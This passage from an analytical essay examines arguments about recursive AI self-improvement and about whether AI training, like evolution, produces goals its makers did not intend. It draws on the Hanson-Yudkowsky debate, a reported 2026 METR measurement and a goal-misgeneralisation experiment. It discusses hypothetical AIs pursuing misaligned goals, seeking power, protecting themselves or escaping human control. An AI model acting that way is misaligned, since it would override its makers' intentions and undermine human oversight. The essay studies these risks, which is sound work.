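Ord's main criticism is that such formulas treat improvement as continuous. In practice, someone has to design, train and test a new AI before it can help to build the next one. Suppose recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so the rate of improvement is *I*². Under this formula, intelligence that starts at 1 becomes infinite after one year. If each round of improvement instead takes a year and adds *I*², intelligence goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806, which is extraordinarily fast growth but never reaches infinity.

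Runaway growth could become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement got shorter and shorter. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could shorten the rounds indefinitely. He therefore expects any runaway growth to be faster than exponential for a while, then stop accelerating in this way when the rounds can't get any shorter. Growth would stay finite, but the first few rounds could still be dangerous.

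### Hanson's objections

Hanson thought Yudkowsky was using the wrong concepts. In *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism* (2008), he described Yudkowsky's theory as a "new untested" one and contrasted it with what social scientists already know about innovation. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), Hanson added that thousands of researchers had spent decades vetting the concepts used to study economic growth.

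Yudkowsky objected to Hanson's grouping of human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI as sudden accelerations in growth. He argued that anyone who accepts this grouping has nearly accepted Hanson's conclusion. A commenter fairly replied that "optimization process" is a very broad category too. Yudkowsky and Hanson were both extrapolating from a few past events to one that hadn't happened, and each had chosen a category that made his own extrapolation look natural.

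Hanson also compared the theory with the historical record. He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations on three levels. New kinds of optimiser, such as natural selection and brains with culture, rank highest. Changes to how an existing optimiser works, such as cells, sex, writing and science, come second, and ordinary inventions come last. If the ranking is right, growth should have sped up most when a new kind of optimiser appeared.

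Hanson listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), thread-like microbes (3.5), single-celled organisms with nuclei (1.8), sexual reproduction (1.1) and many-celled animals (0.6). Perhaps two of these belong to the middle level and none to the top. In human history, the arrival of humans, farming and industry each seems to have raised the growth rate by a similar amount, although only the first involved a new kind of optimiser. He doubted that writing had led to farming, since few people could write and what they wrote was of little use to farmers. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. He guessed that industry had needed networks of specialists, which only a large enough economy could support.

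Hanson's other example was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better tools, including tools for building tools. Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse and developed an early form of hypertext, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that these usually come from a large community. He argued that, similarly, an AI that can rewrite itself may not have the wisdom to do it well.

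### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered in November 2008 with *Observing Optimization*, which is also in Hanson and Yudkowsky. He said it had never occurred to him to derive predictions about growth rates from his theory. He was interested in how quickly a process finds improvements, and the size of a population is a poor guide to that. Suppose a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but needs 10% more food. It will replace the old kind, but a forest that could feed 110 of the old wolves will feed only 100 of the new ones. A biologist who counted wolves would think evolution had gone backwards. Similarly, many human inventions have been better weapons, which probably didn't increase the population.

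Sex should have sped up the spread of new adaptations and allowed organisms to maintain more genetic information. But Yudkowsky wasn't sure whether this should have produced more species or fewer, and he thought either effect would be hard to detect in fossils.

In a companion essay, *Life's Story Continues*, he denied that he was ranking innovations by level. He thought the speed of optimisation depends on how many good improvements are within reach, what resources go into the search, and how efficiently the process uses them. An ordinary innovation can have an enormous effect if it brings many others within reach, as when animals developed specialised cells. Changes to the optimiser are rare because a gene that would speed up evolution over a thousand generations disappears unless it also benefits its carriers within the next generation or two. The scarcity of such changes in the past therefore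 doesn't show that they are weak or hard to find.

This is a good answer to the fossil evidence, and Hanson agreed that an innovation's effect depends on much more than its level. But the theory then has so many adjustable parts that almost any history would fit it. Yudkowsky himself had trouble applying it, and thought it was a matter of taste whether cells count as a change to the optimiser. Hanson replied that if the theory didn't connect to the historical record, he hoped Yudkowsky had some other data to connect it to.

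Yudkowsky answered that he would need a close fit to the data to predict how fast an AI economy would double, but not to answer an easier question, such as whether growth would be smooth. The cases in the table suggest that this question isn't easy. Whether an AI takes five years or five thousand to become a hundred times more intelligent depends entirely on how recalcitrance changes, which we can't learn from the history of life or technology.

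### Measurements in 2026

In 2008, nobody could measure how much AI was speeding up AI research. METR has now tried to do so at the AI company Anthropic, where it spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It published the results on 5 November 2026. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that METR used an index combining scores from many tests. Anthropic's best models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR estimates that progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests are, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, so the result again depends heavily on the scale.

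METR guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version of its report omits the evidence. If the guess is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of the current speed of 1.9, or a little under 40%. By this rough estimate, Anthropic hasn't reached Bostrom's crossover, because people and other inputs still account for most of the progress.

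Anthropic defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is automating the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not work on its report, thinks the report shows that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear.

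The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its predictions because of the report. In Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the forecasters expect that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. In August, even the forecaster with the earliest prediction gave only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything before 2028 still range from 35% to 65%. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress was at about 65% of the pace the scenario had predicted. They raised the figure to about 75% in July.

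METR's result is good evidence that the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument now exists. It doesn't show which row of the table we are in, because progress could double in speed once and then settle at the new rate. That depends on whether AI researchers improve faster than the remaining problems get harder. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this from past data by comparing how fast AI software had improved with how fast the number of human researchers had grown. They found that the software had probably improved faster. If that pattern continued once AI did the research, each improvement would bring the next one sooner. But the data come from a period when people did the research and computing power was also growing.

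Events have also differed from what Yudkowsky pictured in 2008. He later acknowledged that he was surprised AI had become much more capable without any self-improvement. The feedback METR measured involves a large company's people, chips and experiments, which is closer to Hanson's picture of innovation than a single program rewriting its own code would be.

### From evolution to training

Yudkowsky also uses natural selection to argue that training is an unreliable way to give an AI a goal. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue roughly as follows. Selection kept whichever genes led to more offspring, but the desires it gave people, such as a taste for sugar and fat, tended to have that effect only in their ancestors' world. When people became clever enough to create new options, they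 satisfied those desires directly, with ice cream, contraception and even sucralose, a sweetener with almost no energy.

Training an AI resembles natural selection in one respect, because it keeps whatever scores well and nobody writes the AI's goals into it. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an AI will end up with preferences related to its training in complicated ways. These may cause little trouble while the AI has few options, but a superintelligent AI could satisfy them in ways that have nothing to do with what its makers wanted and that leave no room for people. The argument requires only that selection favoured some results and people want others, not that selection maximises fitness, which it often fails to do.

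The human case shows that a system's goals can differ from the standard used to select it. Yudkowsky and Soares need the much stronger claim that this normally happens. Humans are the only species that became able to plan on this scale, so we can't judge from this comparison alone how likely such a difference is. The likelihood depends on how closely training resembles selection.

Quintin Pope, one of the two researchers who proposed shard theory, thinks evolution is a poor comparison for AI training. In *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), a response to an interview in which Yudkowsky had used the same comparison, Pope argued that training an AI is much more like a person's learning during life than like evolution. Selection could change only genes, which build a brain and its reward circuits, and could not adjust what a particular person had learned. A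 training algorithm changes the network's connections directly in response to what the network does, much as experience changes a brain.

On this view, people like ice cream because they have eaten it and their brains rewarded them for it. A company that doesn't want an AI to acquire an equivalent taste should avoid rewarding the AI for it. Pope also denied that humans are trained in one environment and released into another. People today learned what to want from the world they grew up in, not from the savannah, so ancient and modern humans are more like two AIs trained on different data.

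In another essay that year, Pope used the same distinction against the argument that AI abilities will grow suddenly. Selection makes one round of changes per generation, while a brain learns continuously, over more than 600 million seconds in twenty years. Human abilities rose sharply once language allowed people to pass that learning on. AI training already carries learning over from one step to the next, so Pope expected no similar jump from that cause. He accepted that progress could still become very fast if AIs did AI research, a feedback that METR has since tried to measure.

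Pope's comparison is better for understanding how an AI acquires its preferences, and it makes the problem look more manageable, but it doesn't remove the problem. A boy whose parents praise him for a tidy room may learn to push everything under the bed, because they reward what they can see, which is not quite what they want. People who train AIs are in the same position. Pope's point about environments is also weaker for AI than for humans, because companies train an AI in one set of circumstances and then release it into others, where it can encounter new options with preferences it has already formed.

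There is direct evidence of this that doesn't rely on evolution. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it ran through obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the end. This is a real case of the mistake that Hubinger and colleagues had imagined in a maze with red doors. It doesn't show that the agent was a mesa-optimiser, searching internally for ways to reach its own goal. The researchers could also have prevented the failure by moving the coin around during training, which supports Pope's view that careful training can remove particular faults, although this is harder to do for situations that nobody has thought of.

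In a related argument from 2023, the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks claimed that competition between companies would act as natural selection on AIs and favour selfish ones, which would seek power and protect themselves. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The selfish machine?* that selection becomes less like evolution in the wild as intelligent people direct it more. They compare AI development to domestication, in which breeders choose animals for traits such as obedience and docility. Companies have strong reasons to choose the same traits in AIs, so even fierce competition need not produce selfish ones. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs which escaped human control and reproduced by themselves could be very dangerous.

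Domestication is a good reason not to expect AIs to inherit the drives of wild animals. It is a weaker reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who claim only that AIs' goals will differ from what their makers selected for, not that AIs will be selfish in the way animals are. Breeders have had this problem too. They bred border collies to herd sheep, but some collies also try to herd children and cars. Owners can live with this because they can put the dog on a lead. Much of the disagreement is about whether people will notice and be able to correct such faults in an AI before it becomes more capable than they are. Natural selection involved no foresight or inspection of results, whereas companies can plan ahead and inspect theirs, so we can infer very little from human evolution about how well they will manage.

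### Whether the name assumes the conclusion

Some readers thought the term "optimisation process" biased the discussion before anyone made an argument. In 2012, someone on LessWrong proposed calling a future AI a "really powerful optimization process", because "AI" has too many misleading associations. A critic objected that this assumes the conclusion. If people are arguing about whether the Moon is made of Gouda, he wrote, it doesn't help to rename it the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball". He suspected that outsiders would see the new name as a sneaky way to shift the burden of proof.

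Others answered that introducing a concept doesn't commit anyone to thinking that an example of it exists. One participant had started to talk about optimisers because much of what he wanted to say about intelligence turned out to be true of optimisers in general. He was also fairly confident that all intelligent things are optimisers, but not that all optimisers are intelligent.

A second critic complained more specifically that the phrase suggests something that changes the world to bring about a result fixed in advance. In his view, that describes a frightening AI, but hardly anything people normally call intelligent. One of his examples was a program that designs aeroplane wings by testing millions of shapes in a simulator. It optimises very powerfully, but only inside the simulator, and it has no model of the world and no goals concerning real wings. He also imagined an AI that aims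 to disturb the world as little as possible. The more intelligent it is, the less it changes, so its power would be almost invisible from outside.

Yudkowsky's definition can accommodate the minimal-impact AI, since leaving the world undisturbed can be a very small target. The wing program is a better example because it shows how easily someone could start by discussing a program that solves problems well and end up discussing one that steers the world. Calling both "optimisation processes" makes that step easy to miss, and Skalse's distinction between solving a stated problem and steering one's surroundings helps guard against it.

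However, both arguments about AI can be made without calling anything an optimisation process. One can simply ask whether a program that helps to design its successors will speed up progress, or whether a system chosen for its results will pursue those results in new situations. The wing program could help to design a faster chip, and so contribute to the growth that Bostrom described, without having any aims in the world outside its simulator. The fear that an AI will pursue the wrong goal applies only to systems that act on the world, and anyone who raises it has to show that the AI in question is one of them.
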